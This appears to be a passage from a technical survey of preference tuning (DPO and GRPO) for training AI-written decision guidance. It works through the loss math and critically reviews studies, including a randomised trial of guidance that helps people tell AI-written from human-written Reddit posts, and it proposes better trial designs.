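They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a rater prefers text $e_w$ to text $e_l$ is $\sigma(s(x,e_w)-s(x,e_l))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Both texts are about the same case, so the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. Training the model $\pi_\theta$ to make the observed preferences as likely as possible gives the DPO loss for a pair:

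$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues show that two scores lead to the same preferences and the same best model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the case. Subtracting doctors' unaided accuracy on each scan therefore has no effect in DPO.

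### One pair worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the value that He and colleagues use. Partway through training, the preferred text has a log-ratio of +2, which means that the model is $e^2$ or 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The rejected text has a log-ratio of −1, so the model is 0.37 times as likely to write it. The margin is

$$m=0.1\times\big(2-(-1)\big)=0.3$$

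and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)=-\log 0.574=0.554$. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(e_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(e_l\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient descent makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, here 0.426, is the pair's weight.

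| Log-ratio, preferred text | Log-ratio, rejected text | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| +20 | −10 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| −5 | −8 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical. Pairs get more weight when the model orders them wrongly and very little once it has learned them. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

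The last row shows a weakness of the loss. The model has become much less likely to write either text, and the preferred one has fallen to 0.7% of its original probability, yet the loss is the same as in the second row because it depends only on the difference. The lost probability has gone to other texts, which may never have been scored. Developers can detect this by tracking the probability of the preferred texts during training.

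### What a ranking loses

Suppose three pieces of guidance lead 80%, 79% and 50% of doctors to the right decision. Ranking them discards the size of the gaps, so DPO treats the pair of the first and second the same as the pair of the first and third. The one-point gap in the first pair hardly matters, and that pair's label may well be wrong.

Disagreement among human raters can preserve information about the size of the gap between two texts. If 60% of raters prefer text A to text B, some labels favor each text, and the average loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. A scorer that always gives the same ranking produces no such disagreement, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the formula sets no limit on how far the model moves from the reference model. In practice, developers stop training before the model moves too far.

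Soft labels restore the limit. Instead of marking one text as the winner, developers give the probability $p$ that it is better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of $m=\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is 0.41 for a probability of 0.6 and 2.2 for a probability of 0.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, even the smaller margin raises the odds of the preferred text over the rejected one to 58 times their starting value.

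Soft labels suit a scorer whose reliability developers have measured, for instance by checking how often people decide better with the higher-scoring text at each size of score gap. Hard labels are simpler and do little harm when every pair has a wide gap.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, preference ranking optimisation, which learns from a whole ranked list of texts and uses the differences in their scores to set how strongly the model should separate them. Developers can also set their own weights for the pairs, and would have to if a missed pneumonia should count ten times as much as a false alarm.

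A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the texts is good. If all five texts about a scan mislead doctors, the least misleading one still becomes the preferred text. To avoid this, He and colleagues require every item in a preferred list to pass a test. For guidance, developers could drop cases where even the best text doesn't improve on the decisions doctors make without help.

Preference pairs keep only the order of the scores and discard their size, which is sometimes an advantage. Surrogate scores often have an arbitrary scale, and one text with an extremely high score would dominate a method that uses the scores directly, but in a ranking it counts the same as any other preferred text.

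Some variants of DPO learn from judgments of single texts and don't need pairs. Liu and colleagues distinguish these from methods that learn from comparisons. Single judgments suit data on human decisions, because each doctor reads a scan with one text and is either right or wrong. But developers would then have to correct for some scans being easier than others, which pairs do automatically because both texts are about the same scan.

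Ordinary DPO also assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so it follows the majority. If most labels come from specialists, the model will learn to write for specialists. Liu and colleagues list variants that protect the group that would do worst. When developers know who the readers are, though, making separate pairs for each group is simpler.

### DPO compared with other training methods

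The simplest alternative is to fine-tune the model only on the best-scoring texts. Admoni and colleagues tried this with the same preferred explanations they used for DPO. DPO raised the average score from 18.2 to 20.6, while fine-tuning on the preferred explanations alone lowered it to 10.7. They conclude that the model needs to see the rejected explanations too. The size of the drop is surprising, since the model had written the preferred explanations itself, and poor training settings could explain part of it. The comparison also covers only one model and one dataset.

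Training can also use the score directly, as SLOG's augmented loss does, but only if gradients can pass from the scorer back into the model. Reinforcement learning works with almost any scorer, but the model has to keep generating new texts during training, and the scorer has to score them all.

| Method | Use of the scorer during training | Other models needed alongside the trained one | Uses the size of the score |
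|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best texts | None | None | No |
| DPO | None, unless developers resample | Reference model | Not with hard labels |
| Augmented loss | Supplies a gradient for each example | None | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | Scores each new text | Reference model and critic | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning without a critic | Scores several new texts per case | Reference model | Yes |

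Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It limits the size of each update to keep training stable. It also needs a critic, an extra model that estimates the expected score, so that training can reward texts that score above the estimate. Some newer algorithms, including the one used to train ComplLLM, save memory by dropping the critic and comparing texts about the same case instead.

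Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. They were testing their own method on models with at most 6 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about larger models. The results are also weak evidence about guidance, where the scorer is likely to be less reliable.

DPO is better when labels are slow to collect, since it can reuse the same pairs in every training run. It also makes mistakes easier to find, because developers can read all the pairs before training. Reinforcement learning is better when the scorer is fast, stays accurate on new texts and gives scores whose size matters. Shu and colleagues use reinforcement learning as the last step of their method, after training a decision simulator that can score any text by predicting people's decisions.

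### Teaching assistants as rankers

Woodrow and colleagues built the ranking into teaching assistants' existing work. In a university probability course with about 300 students, the assistants saw two suggested pieces of feedback on each student's answer, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and one from a small Llama model from Meta. They could send either, edit one or write their own.

When the assistant chose a suggestion unchanged, this gave one preference pair. When the assistant edited or wrote feedback, this gave two pairs, because the assistant's text was treated as preferred to both suggestions. Each assignment produced about 1,400 training examples on average, and fine-tuning took about seven hours on three GPUs.

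| Round | Llama model | GPT-4o | Assistant's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before DPO) | 12.5% | 16.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 21.1% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 14.8% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% |

The table shows whose feedback the assistants used. It leaves out the fourth round, when a software bug hid the students' equations from the models. After DPO, assistants chose the Llama model's feedback more often than GPT-4o's in every round shown. But the problems changed each round and a single assistant graded each problem, so differences between rounds may reflect the problem or the grader. In three of the four rounds, assistants used their own words more than half the time.

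Better evidence comes from a blind comparison in which ten current or former course staff judged feedback on three problems. They preferred the DPO model's feedback in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2%. On a five-point scale for insight, the DPO model scored 3.13, GPT-4o scored 2.79, and a version of the Llama model trained only to imitate past feedback scored 2.82. Training on comparisons therefore brought the feedback closer to the staff's standards, while imitation alone did little.

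These results measure what teaching staff like, but the feedback is for students. GPT-4o's grading scored the DPO model's feedback lower for including suggestions for improvement (0.16 out of 1) than GPT-4o's own feedback (0.23) or the teachers' (0.32). Students may need those suggestions. Woodrow and colleagues didn't test whether students learned more or changed their work.

### Automatic scores as rankers

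Admoni and colleagues wanted explanations that reflect what the model relied on. Their models answered multiple-choice questions and then explained the answers. An attribution method estimated how much each word of the question influenced the answer and how much it influenced the explanation. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of influences, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

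DPO raised this score in most tests with two Llama models. When training and testing used the same dataset, answer accuracy changed by at most 1.5%. When the datasets differed, accuracy sometimes changed more, and in one case it fell from 81.3% to 77.7%. With a Qwen model, the score of the worst explanations rose only from 10.83 to 10.87. Admoni and colleagues say the trend holds there, but a change this small could easily be chance.

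The gains also depended on the attribution method, and training on one method's scores brought little improvement on another's. When two methods ranked the same five explanations, they agreed on the best one about 20% of the time, which is chance level. Preference pairs from one method would therefore carry little information about the other's ranking. With guidance, DPO will likewise train the model toward whatever the chosen scorer ranks highly, even if an equally reasonable scorer would rank the texts differently.

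The study didn't test whether the explanations help anyone. Three people rated 80 explanations for plausibility, and their average rating was nearly the same before DPO (2.92 out of 3) and after (2.88).

He et al. checked their explanations more directly. Their model reads two responses and lists features that may have led a reward model to prefer one of them. To test a feature, another language model adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The feature passes if adding it raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score. Each preference pair consists of a preferred list of features that passed and a rejected list of features that failed.

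The explainer first learned to imitate 4,825 lists written by GPT-4o, then trained with DPO on pairs built from 4,000 further cases. For one reward model, the share of features that passed rose from 32% after imitation to 48% after DPO, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. DPO raised the pass rate for all nine combinations of explainer and reward model, by 5 to 16 points. Training on comparisons can therefore take a model beyond the one it imitated. Still, most features failed, and the test counts any change in the right direction, however small. A feature with only random effects would pass about one time in four.

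In this study the reward model is the right judge of the explanations because they are about it. An explanation can be accurate even when the reward model is wrong. For example, two responses to the equation $2v-24+26=0$, whose solution is −1, were both incorrect. One worked through the steps and reached 24, while the other gave only the answer 4. The reward model preferred the first response, and the explainer correctly named the step-by-step presentation as one reason.

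He and colleagues also used the explanations to find features that reward models overvalue, and made training data to correct the models. On a benchmark of such weaknesses, the corrected reward models scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than reward models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Language models selected the features, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would help a person find them.

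### AI judges for training, separate evaluators for the test

*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to explain film recommendations. An existing method finds which films would have to be removed from a person's viewing history for the top recommendation to drop out of the top five. The list often contains more than ten films, so a language model summarises it in a phrase such as "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s".

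For training, Cahlik and colleagues used prompted AI judges to score pairs of summaries. For the final test, they used classifiers trained on human labels, so that the model wouldn't get credit just for writing summaries that the AI judges score highly. These classifiers agreed with people about 91% of the time on 100 test examples for each task. But the researchers also used such classifiers to choose which trained version to report, so the test isn't entirely independent.

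They combined seven methods for finding the films with three language models, which gave 21 comparisons.

| Measure | Rose with DPO | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (matches the films on the list) | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Informativeness (matches them more than the person's other films) | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Linguistic quality | 6 | 2 | 13 |

Some of the gain in correctness came from vaguer summaries. In one comparison, DPO raised the share of films on the list that the summaries matched from 32% to 52%. But it also raised the share of the person's other films that they matched from 21% to 39%, so informativeness rose only from 0.11 to 0.13. The share of summaries with good linguistic quality fell from 86% to 59%. Another comparison showed a real improvement, with correctness rising by 11 points and the match with other films by only 4.

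The AI judges were also supposed to reward good language, so the decline suggests that their ratings of it differed from people's. For one summary, about drama films from the 1960s to the 1990s, the judge gave the language 0.89 out of 1 and the classifier gave it 0.

None of the four studies measured decision quality.

| Study | What ranked the pairs | Final test | Human choices or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
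| Woodrow and colleagues | Teaching assistants' choices | Blind comparison by course staff | Which feedback staff preferred and sent |
| Admoni and colleagues | An attribution score | Attribution scores | Plausibility ratings of 80 texts |
| He and colleagues | A reward model's response to edits | The same reward model and an AI judge | None |
| Cahlik and colleagues | AI judges | Classifiers trained on human labels | Labels for training the classifiers |

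### Which costs remain

Preference tuning doesn't require written demonstrations, because the model learns from comparisons between existing texts. Developers may still want some demonstrations at the start, so that the model produces the right kind of text before anyone compares it. For this reason, Woodrow and colleagues first trained their model on past feedback, and He and colleagues first trained theirs on GPT-4o's lists.

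DPO always removes the reinforcement learning loop, with its critic and its constant generation of new texts. It also removes the separate reward model if people rank the pairs. If a surrogate scorer ranks them, developers have still built something very like a reward model, though they don't have to run it throughout training.

Preference fine-tuning still requires ranked pairs, and ranking them can take far more work than the fine-tuning itself. The main attribution method in Admoni et al. runs the model on altered versions of each question, 500 times for the answer and 500 times for each of the five explanations, or 3,000 runs per question. He et al. needed two rewrites and two new scores for every feature they tested, while DPO took about two hours on one graphics card for their smaller models.

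The imbalance is even greater with human decisions. Five pieces of guidance for each of 4,000 scans make 20,000 texts. Ranking them with four decisions per text would take 80,000 decisions, almost four times as many as Shu and colleagues collected in four months.

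## Testing trained guidance on people

Most developers of trained guidance have tested it on other models or asked people what they thought of it. Shu and colleagues tested theirs on people deciding whether social media posts were AI-written. Their method, HD-RL, uses a decision simulator's predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. A randomised trial compared HD-RL with three other ways of training the same model.

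### Collecting the decisions

The human-written posts came from Reddit and predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Shu and colleagues kept 2,260 posts of 50 to 250 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a short summary of each post, then turned the summary into a new post about as long as the original. They told it to sound like a real Reddit user and to avoid giveaways such as emojis, bullet points and words in groups of three. They used 60% of the combined 4,520 posts to train the simulator, 25% for fine-tuning and 15% for the trial.

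Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1) wrote guidance for the first group, and Shu and colleagues kept the two most different texts for each post. Each text was a list of two to six points, each beginning "Look for". The researchers chose this format because it is quick to read and makes people go back to the post to check for each feature.

The participants were unpaid visitors to a public research website. For each decision, they read a post with one piece of guidance, chose "human" or "AI", and then saw the right answer. They could stop whenever they liked, and made 8.7 decisions on average. In total, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions, of which 51.3% were correct.

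Participants answered "human" for 61.2% of the human-written posts and 58.8% of the AI-written ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The model that wrote the guidance affected how often participants answered "human", but not how often they were right.

| Guidance written by | Correct on human-written posts | Correct on AI-written posts | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 37% | 51.5% |
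| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% | 42% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56% | 47% | 51.5% |

Participants may have leaned towards "human" partly because they expected fewer AI-written posts. The project description said that each post came from a person or an AI, but not that half were AI-written. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that participants need enough information to work out the best decision in principle, which often includes how often each answer is correct. Someone who expects one AI-written post in five has good reason to answer "human" when in doubt, and nine rounds of feedback are too few to correct that expectation.

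### The decision simulator

The simulator predicts how likely a person is to answer "AI" after reading a post and its guidance. A frozen copy of the language model Qwen 3.6 converts the post and guidance into 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each turn these numbers into a probability, and the simulator averages the five probabilities. As in the second stage of VL-Guide-S, only the small part after the language model learns from the human data.

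Shu and colleagues tested the simulator on posts held back from its training. The table includes two measures of error. Log loss is the average cross-entropy, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the answer, which counts as 1 for "AI" and 0 for "human".

| | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit for any simulator | 72.9% | 0.49 | 0.17 |
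| Simulator with post and guidance | 71.0% | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Simulator with post only | 60.8% | 0.62 | n/a |

Without the guidance, the simulator is barely more accurate than always predicting "human", which would be right about 60% of the time, so most of its accuracy comes from the guidance. This matters because training compares different guidance for the same post, and a simulator that responded only to the post would give every version the same score.

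The comparison with the limit is less convincing. To calculate the limit, Shu and colleagues predicted each person's answer from all the answers people had given to the same post and guidance, including that person's own. With only about four answers for each combination of post and guidance, this makes people look more predictable than they are. If four people each toss a coin, the more common result accounts for 68.75% of the tosses on average, but nobody can expect to predict the next toss correctly more than half the time.

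For the Brier score, a simple formula corrects the problem. If $K$ people answer and each has probability $p$ of answering "AI", the score calculated from their own answers is on average

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)p(1-p)$$

while the best possible score for a new person is $p(1-p)$. With 3.9 answers per pair, the reported limit of 0.17 becomes about 0.23. The simulator's score on new posts was 0.18, which is better than should be possible for predicting individual answers. Perhaps the researchers scored it against the majority answer for each pair, which is easier to predict. Whatever the reason, the figures don't show that the simulator is close to perfect, and the trial is a better test of whether it is useful.

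### From prediction to reward

Let $q$ be the simulator's probability that a person will decide correctly with a piece of guidance. The reward is

$$r=\max\{1+\log q,\,-5\}$$

A text with $q=0.6$ gets a reward of $1-0.51=0.49$, and a text with $q=0.3$ gets $1-1.20=-0.20$. Halving $q$ lowers the reward by 0.69 however low $q$ already is, so the logarithm penalizes guidance that misleads nearly everyone more than a reward equal to $q$ would. The lower limit of −5 applies only when $q$ is below 0.25%.

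Training also penalises distance from the reference model, and it penalises length at 0.001 per token (a word or part of a word). If a text with $q=0.6$ grows by 100 tokens, $q$ has to rise to about 0.66 to offset the added penalty.

HD-RL uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the reinforcement learning algorithms that do without a critic. The model writes eight pieces of guidance for a post, without knowing who wrote it. The simulator scores them, and the reward of each text $k$ becomes an advantage:

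$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative one less likely. Suppose the eight texts for a post have these predictions:

| Predicted share of correct decisions | Texts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.08 | −1.96 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.31 | −0.70 |
| 60% | 3 | 0.49 | +0.33 |
| 70% | 2 | 0.64 | +1.19 |

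Dividing by the standard deviation puts every post on the same scale. If the predictions for another post all lay between 94% and 97%, the advantages would be about as large as those in the table, so the model would learn just as much from differences that hardly matter and may be smaller than the simulator's errors. Dividing also cancels much of the extra weight that the logarithm gives to posts that most people get wrong. Shu and colleagues did not compare the logarithm with a reward equal to $q$, but they suggest doing so in future work.

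### The trial

The trial compared four versions of Qwen 3.6. HD-RL's version learned from the simulator trained on human decisions. The second went through the same steps, but with 21,263 decisions that Qwen had made while role-playing a participant instead of human decisions. The third wrote guidance followed by a verdict, and GRPO rewarded it with +1 when the verdict was right and −1 when it was wrong. The fourth used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs ranked by an AI judge.

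Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 693 people to one of the four versions. Each person saw posts not used in training, with guidance from their assigned version. The table gives estimated accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals, for each kind of post.

| Trained on | People | Decisions | Human-written posts | AI-written posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions (HD-RL) | 230 | 2,488 | 66.6% (62.8–70.1) | 60.7% (56.6–64.6) | 63.7% |
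| Synthetic decisions | 136 | 1,572 | 61.8% (57.0–66.4) | 48.2% (43.3–53.1) | 55.1% |
| Its own accuracy | 119 | 1,282 | 61.0% (55.8–65.9) | 48.1% (42.7–53.6) | 54.6% |
| AI judge's preferences | 208 | 2,113 | 57.6% (53.5–61.7) | 44.3% (40.1–48.5) | 51.0% |

The overall interval for HD-RL is 60.4% to 66.8%. It doesn't overlap with the intervals for synthetic decisions (50.9% to 59.2%) or the AI judge (47.5% to 54.5%), and HD-RL's lead over each of the three alternatives is statistically significant.

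Most of HD-RL's lead comes from AI-written posts, where it was more than 12 points ahead of every alternative. On human-written posts, it clearly beat only the version trained on the AI judge's preferences. Its leads of about 5 points over the other two could be due to chance.

These percentages are estimates from a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between people and between posts. If $P$ is the probability of a correct decision, the model is

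$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{arm}}+\beta_{\text{AI}}\,y+\beta_{\text{arm}\times\text{AI}}\,y+\beta_{\text{trial}}\,t+u_{\text{person}}+u_{\text{post}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for an AI-written post and 0 for a human-written one, and $t$ is the decision's place in the person's sequence, measured from the average. The last two terms represent the person's skill and the post's difficulty. The baseline is HD-RL on human-written posts, with $\beta_0=0.688$, which converts to 66.6%. For the AI judge's arm on AI-written posts, the model adds −0.380 for the arm, −0.253 for the kind of post and −0.285 for the combination, which brings the total to −0.230, or 44.3%.

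The person term is needed because many decisions come from the same people. If someone who is good at recognizing AI writing makes 50 decisions, most will be right whatever the guidance. Treating all decisions as independent would give HD-RL a margin of error of 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The person term may also explain why the estimate is lower than the plain share of correct decisions, which was 65.6% for HD-RL. If people who make more decisions are also more accurate, they raise the plain share.

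The model has no term for the individual piece of guidance, although an average of 3.7 people read each of HD-RL's texts. People who read the same unusually good or bad text would give similar answers, so the intervals are probably slightly too narrow.

The sizes of the four groups are harder to explain. Shu and colleagues attribute the differences to random assignment. But if each person had been equally likely to join each group, a split as uneven as 230, 136, 208 and 119 would occur less than once in a billion trials. The chances may have been unequal by design, which would not be a problem. However, if some groups opened later than others, they may have drawn different visitors, which would make the comparison less reliable.

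The intervals also account only for uncertainty from which people and posts were chosen. It appears that each method was trained only once, and a second run could produce a better or worse model.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial had no arm without guidance, so it doesn't show how much any of the four versions helped. The 51.3% from the data collection can't serve as a no-guidance baseline, because those participants also had guidance, which may have misled them.

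Other studies suggest that people without help do little better than chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written texts and 64% of human-written ones. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people correctly identified the origin of AI-written content 44.6% of the time when it was true and 58.6% when it was fake. HD-RL's 63.7% is probably better than people would have scored alone, but the studies used different posts. If people without guidance would have scored 57%, HD-RL's guidance added about 7 points and the other three versions lowered accuracy.

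Feedback could also account for some of the accuracy. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. Participants who saw the right answer after every pair scored 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't, and neither group had any guidance. If the website in the HD-RL trial revealed the answers, as it did during data collection, all four groups received feedback too. It probably helped them less, because their odds of a correct answer rose by only 1% with each post, compared with about 5% with each pair in the Czech study. Adding a group with feedback but no guidance would show how much of the accuracy came from feedback.

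The trial also had no arm in which people saw a plain verdict. The version trained for its own accuracy was right about 85.7% of test posts, but people who read its guidance were right 54.6% of the time. If people had instead seen its verdicts, followed them on just 37% of the posts, and been right 51% of the time on the rest, they would have matched HD-RL's 63.7%.

Showing people a direct prediction from a more accurate model may not improve their decisions. In the toxicity experiment by Guo and colleagues, people who saw one did no better than people who saw a weaker recommendation. But the choice between guidance and a verdict matters more as models improve. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the strongest models rarely mistake a fully human document for AI writing. Across models, detection accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a general index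 of capability. For this task, accuracy alone can't justify preferring guidance, unless guidance helps people catch errors that they would have accepted in a verdict.

The worst-performing arm is the hardest to interpret, because it differed from HD-RL in two ways at once.

| Source of the training signal | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator trained on human decisions | 63.7% | No arm |
| AI judge | No arm | 51.0% |

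The 12.7-point gap could come from the judge, the algorithm, the training texts or a combination of these. DPO learned from two texts per post, written by other models, while GRPO used eight new texts from the model in training. So the result is not evidence that DPO is unsuitable for guidance. To test that, developers could have the simulator rank pairs of Qwen's own texts and then train on those pairs with DPO.

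The comparison with synthetic decisions is much cleaner because the two versions differed only in whether the decisions came from people or from Qwen. The 8.6-point gap between them is the trial's best evidence that collecting human decisions was worth the effort.

### Arms for a fuller test

A test that filled these gaps would need five arms:

| What people see | What the arm is for |
|---|---|
| The case alone | Shows whether guidance helps at all |
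| Guidance from the model before fine-tuning | Shows whether the training helped |
| Guidance trained with reinforcement learning on the simulator's scores | The guidance under test |
| Guidance trained with DPO on the simulator's rankings | Separates the algorithm from the signal |
| A plain verdict from the most accurate model available | Shows what people gain or lose by not seeing an answer |

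All participants should get the same feedback and learn how common each answer is. For X-rays, no feedback would be better, since doctors rarely learn the right answer straight away.

Developers could assign guidance case by case, so that the same person decides some cases with it and some without. This takes fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison. But someone who has read "Look for neatly balanced contrasts" on one post may still look for them on a later post shown without guidance, which would make the guidance appear less useful than it is. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that assigning help case by case generally gives biased estimates when earlier help affects later decisions. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. Assigning each person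 to one arm, as Shu and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

### Deliberately wrong guidance

A trained model will sometimes write guidance that points to the wrong answer, but perhaps too rarely for a trial to measure the effect. Developers can add wrong guidance on purpose, as in the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The first few texts should be correct, as they were in that experiment. Wang and Baiocchi cite evidence that early mistakes make people rely on a system less, so starting with wrong guidance would make people look more careful than they will be later.

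Guidance that gives no verdict needs a different kind of error. One way to produce it is to give a model the wrong answer and have it list features of the case that fit that answer. The guidance can then mislead even if every statement is true, for example by pointing out informal words in an AI-written post. A second set of texts could describe features that aren't there, since readers can catch those errors by checking the case.

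Developers should report accuracy separately for right and wrong guidance. If people are right a share $A_r$ of the time with right guidance, $A_w$ with wrong guidance and $A_0$ without any, guidance stops helping when the share of wrong texts exceeds

$$w^*=\frac{A_r-A_0}{A_r-A_w}$$

If people decide correctly 75% of the time with right guidance, 35% with wrong guidance and 57% with none, guidance stops helping once 45% of the texts are wrong. Suppose a more forceful style raises accuracy with right guidance to 80% but lowers it with wrong guidance to 20%, which reduces this limit to 38%. The forceful style gives better results when one text in ten is wrong (74% correct decisions against 71%) and worse results when four in ten are (56% against 59%). In a test with only right guidance, the forceful style would always score higher.

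### Unfamiliar cases

Nobody in the HD-RL trial saw a version of a post that the model had trained on. But GPT-5.4 wrote all the AI posts from one set of instructions, so the trained guidance may rely on habits that other models don't share. A stronger test would include posts by models not used in training and posts on subjects absent from the training data. For X-rays, the equivalent would be scans from a different hospital.

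The people should also be new, because anyone who made decisions during the data collection has already had practice with feedback. A website that recognises visitors by a browser cookie, as this one did, can't exclude people who return on another device.

### Time taken

Shu and colleagues penalised long guidance during training but reported no decision times for the trial. Reading guidance takes time that a doctor or moderator could spend on other cases. Suppose people take 20 seconds per post and are right 57% of the time without guidance, and take 35 seconds and are right 64% of the time with it. Over 100 posts, the guidance would add 25 minutes and seven correct decisions, or about three and a half minutes per additional correct decision. That would be worth the time for a chest X-ray but not for a comment on a website.

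Guidance could also help simply by slowing people down. If this is a concern, the test could make everyone wait the same minimum time before answering.

### Decisions after the guidance is gone

A test has to take guidance away to show whether people have learned from it or come to depend on it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people have help throughout, some never have it, some start partway through and some stop partway through. In a simple version, each person makes 30 decisions, and those who start or stop having help do so after the 20th. The accuracies below are invented to show the calculation.

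| Decisions 1–20 | Decisions 21–30 | Accuracy on the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | No guidance | 57% |
| No guidance | Guidance | 66% |
| Guidance | Guidance | 64% |
| Guidance | No guidance | 54% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which the table makes it possible to calculate:

- The immediate effect is what guidance does for people who have never had it, here 66 − 57 = +9 points.
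- The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use, here 64 − 66 = −2 points.
- The global effect is the sum of the two, here +7 points.
- The skilling effect compares people who have lost the guidance with people who never had it, here 54 − 57 = −3 points.

An ordinary trial would show only the +7. The −3 would matter to a hospital whose system sometimes fails or whose doctors also work in places that don't have it.

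Several recent experiments found that people who had used AI help did no better, or did worse, than others once they worked without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a board game finished with 27.3 of 64 discs with an AI's help and 21.5 without it, but the help gave no reliable advantage in later rounds played alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly gave some of its 354 participants an AI assistant for fraction problems. After losing the assistant, they did worse than the control group and gave up more easily. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items per minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. This evidence is weaker, because the people who asked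 for help may already have been worse at puzzles.

In the fraction experiment, people could ask the AI for the answer. Guidance leaves more of the work to the reader, so it may have a better effect on skill. In the experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people who saw a fact without a recommendation later closed 34% of the gap between their earlier score and a perfect one, compared with 14% for people who were only told whether their answers were right. But the later questions came in the same session and covered the same food concepts.

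In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) sets a stricter standard for testing people who check whether claims are true. The final test should come after a delay, use new claims and allow no AI help. It should also include a group that practised the same task without AI. Without that group, a test might show that people learned from the guidance even though they would have learned more by practising without AI.

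Trattner also warns against treating the immediate drop in accuracy when help is removed as a loss of skill. In the invented table, people who had used guidance for 20 decisions were right 64% of the time if they kept it and 54% if they lost it. Most of that 10-point difference is the benefit of having guidance, since those who lost it did only 3 points worse than people who never had any.

### How many people the test needs

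The formula for comparing two proportions assumes that every decision is independent, which isn't true when each person makes many. Medical trials have the same problem when they assign whole hospitals to a treatment. The usual correction, as *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* explains, is to multiply the sample size by a design effect:

$$\text{DE}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

In a test of guidance, $m$ is the number of decisions per person, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. The review *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* confirms that the correction also works for binary outcomes, such as right or wrong.

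The HD-RL trial gives a rough value for $\rho$. Its interval for HD-RL is 1.7 times as wide as it would be if the 2,488 decisions were independent, which implies a design effect of about 2.9. The same calculation gives about 2.8 for synthetic decisions and 2.7 for the AI judge. With about 11 decisions per person, a design effect of 2.8 corresponds to $\rho=0.18$. The table uses these values, with 5% significance and 80% power.

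| Accuracy in the two arms | Decisions per arm if independent | Decisions per arm, corrected | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 55% | 373 | 1,040 | 95 |
| 65% and 60% | 1,470 | 4,100 | 370 |
| 65% and 62% | 4,030 | 11,300 | 1,030 |

All four arms of the HD-RL trial were large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, and none was large enough for 5.

Asking each person for more decisions doesn't help much. With 50 decisions per person, a test still needs about 290 people per arm to detect the 5-point difference, and they make 14,400 decisions instead of 4,100. Because 18% of the variation lies between people, the test needs at least about 260 people per arm, however many decisions each person makes.

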